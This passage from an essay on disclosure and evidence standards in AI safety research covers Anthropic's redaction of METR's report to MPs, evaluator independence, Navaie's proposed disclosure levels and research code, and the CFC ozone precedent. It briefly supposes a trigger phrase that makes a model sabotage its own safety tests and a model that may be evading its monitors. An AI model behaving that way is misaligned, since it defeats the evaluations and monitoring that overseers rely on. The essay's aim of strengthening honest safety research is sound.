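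On 4 December, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), refused to give a British parliamentary committee the unredacted report, but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day that a good reason not to publish the material did not justify withholding it from MPs, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

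Evaluators may go easy on a company because they want to be invited back. Refusing payment removes one source of pressure. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says that METR takes no compensation for its risk assessments, though companies provide access and free use of their models. Transluce isn't taking payment for its pilot either. But companies still choose their evaluators. METR's blunt reviews of Anthropic suggest that an evaluator can resist the pressure to be lenient, at least when it is well known and other companies also want its approval.

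### A code for the field

Anthropic decides for itself what METR must leave out. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes that a committee make such decisions, with an independent safety reviewer and usually an outside expert in the subject. The members would have to say who could misuse the information, how likely and harmful misuse would be, whether partial release would solve the problem, and when they would reconsider. They would sign a public record of the decision, and others could appeal to a new committee.

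The committee could choose from four levels of disclosure:

| Level | Who sees the evidence |
|---|---|
| L0 | Everyone |
| L1 | Everyone, with hazardous details removed |
| L2 | Approved outsiders, under an agreement |
| L3 | Everyone, but later; the fact of the delay is public now |

Suppose a researcher discovers a phrase that makes a model sabotage its own safety tests. At L1 she could publish how often it worked without revealing the phrase, and at L2 she could give the phrase to another team to check. Byrne was in effect asking Anthropic to move from L1 to L2.

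Disclosure is one of eight principles in a code for researchers. The others include reporting failures as well as successes, matching claims to evidence, having independent teams try to break major results, and keeping an updated list of what researchers don't know. The requirements are stricter for claims with more consequential uses. Someone exploring an idea needs only to label guesses as guesses, list the main uncertainties and disclose conflicts of interest, while a claim used to justify releasing a model or passing a law must meet all eight principles. Navaie suggests independent checks of some papers, chosen by lottery, to keep people from treating the code as a box-ticking exercise.

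Navaie also ran a pilot on ten papers about making AI systems safe. Nine discussed residual risk or uncertainty substantively, but none cited an independent check of its central claim. This suggests that researchers in the field are much better at admitting doubt than at letting others test their work.

Ten papers cannot show much more than that. If one paper in ten across the field had an independent check, a random sample of ten would still contain none about 35 percent of the time. Navaie's 95 percent intervals run from 0 to about 28 percent for the share of papers with an independent check, and from about 60 to 98 percent for the share that discuss uncertainty. Navaie classified all the papers alone, so nobody knows whether a second reader would have agreed, and someone proposing a code has some reason to find that the field needs it. The four papers that reported worst-case or adversarial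 tests were exactly the four about attacking models or making them robust, so a sample with more such papers would have produced a higher figure.

Navaie calls the results indicative and is preparing a study in which two coders will review at least 30 papers. The study will measure how common these practices are, but not whether papers that follow the code reach more accurate conclusions, which nobody has tested yet.

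### Publishing what weakens the warning

An advocate can also earn trust by publishing evidence against her own case. Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina, the chemists who warned in 1974 that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, did this in 1976. They reported that chlorine nitrate, which they had thought too short-lived to matter, survived long enough in the upper atmosphere to hold much of the chlorine that would otherwise destroy ozone.

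The US National Academy of Sciences was then preparing an assessment of CFCs and delayed it to take account of the finding. Its September 1976 report, *Halocarbons: Effects on Stratospheric Ozone*, estimated that continued emissions would eventually destroy about 7 percent of the ozone, with a range of 2 to 20 percent. Including chlorine nitrate had cut the estimate roughly in half. The United States still banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. In the 1980s scientists found that reactions involving chlorine nitrate on the surfaces of polar clouds release chlorine in a form that destroys ozone, which helped explain why the ozone hole over Antarctica was so severe.

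The case shows that a cause can survive an honest correction, but it doesn't show that corrections usually help, since people remember this one partly because Rowland and Molina were later proved right and won a Nobel Prize. They also probably couldn't have hidden the problem for long, because other chemists could study the same compound. A researcher with exclusive access to an AI company's data could hide an inconvenient result much more easily, so publishing it would be stronger evidence of her honesty. An advocate could easily fake such honesty, though, by admitting small errors while keeping quiet about a large one.

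### Early warnings

Strict standards can delay a warning until it is too late. When Rowland and Molina published in 1974, they had laboratory chemistry and calculations, but nobody had observed CFCs depleting the ozone layer. Clear evidence of severe loss came only in 1985. If they had waited for it, another decade of CFCs would have entered the atmosphere, where some of these gases last about a century. AI researchers may have less time, because a model can be in wide use within weeks of the first worrying test.

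A researcher can still speak early if she labels her claim as exploratory. Navaie's code allows this by setting low requirements for exploratory claims. But a senator may quote the claim in support of a bill the next day, and the label may be lost by then, as OpenAI's doubts about GPT-2 were. The label therefore belongs in the same sentence as the claim, where it is harder to cut. It also needs a date, or a researcher could call her claim preliminary for years without testing it.

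The evaluator with the six deleted logs might announce: "There is perhaps a 5 percent chance that this model is evading its monitors. We are repeating the tests with more disk space and will publish the results by 1 March, whatever they show." If she has published nothing by 2 March, anyone who read the warning can ask her why.
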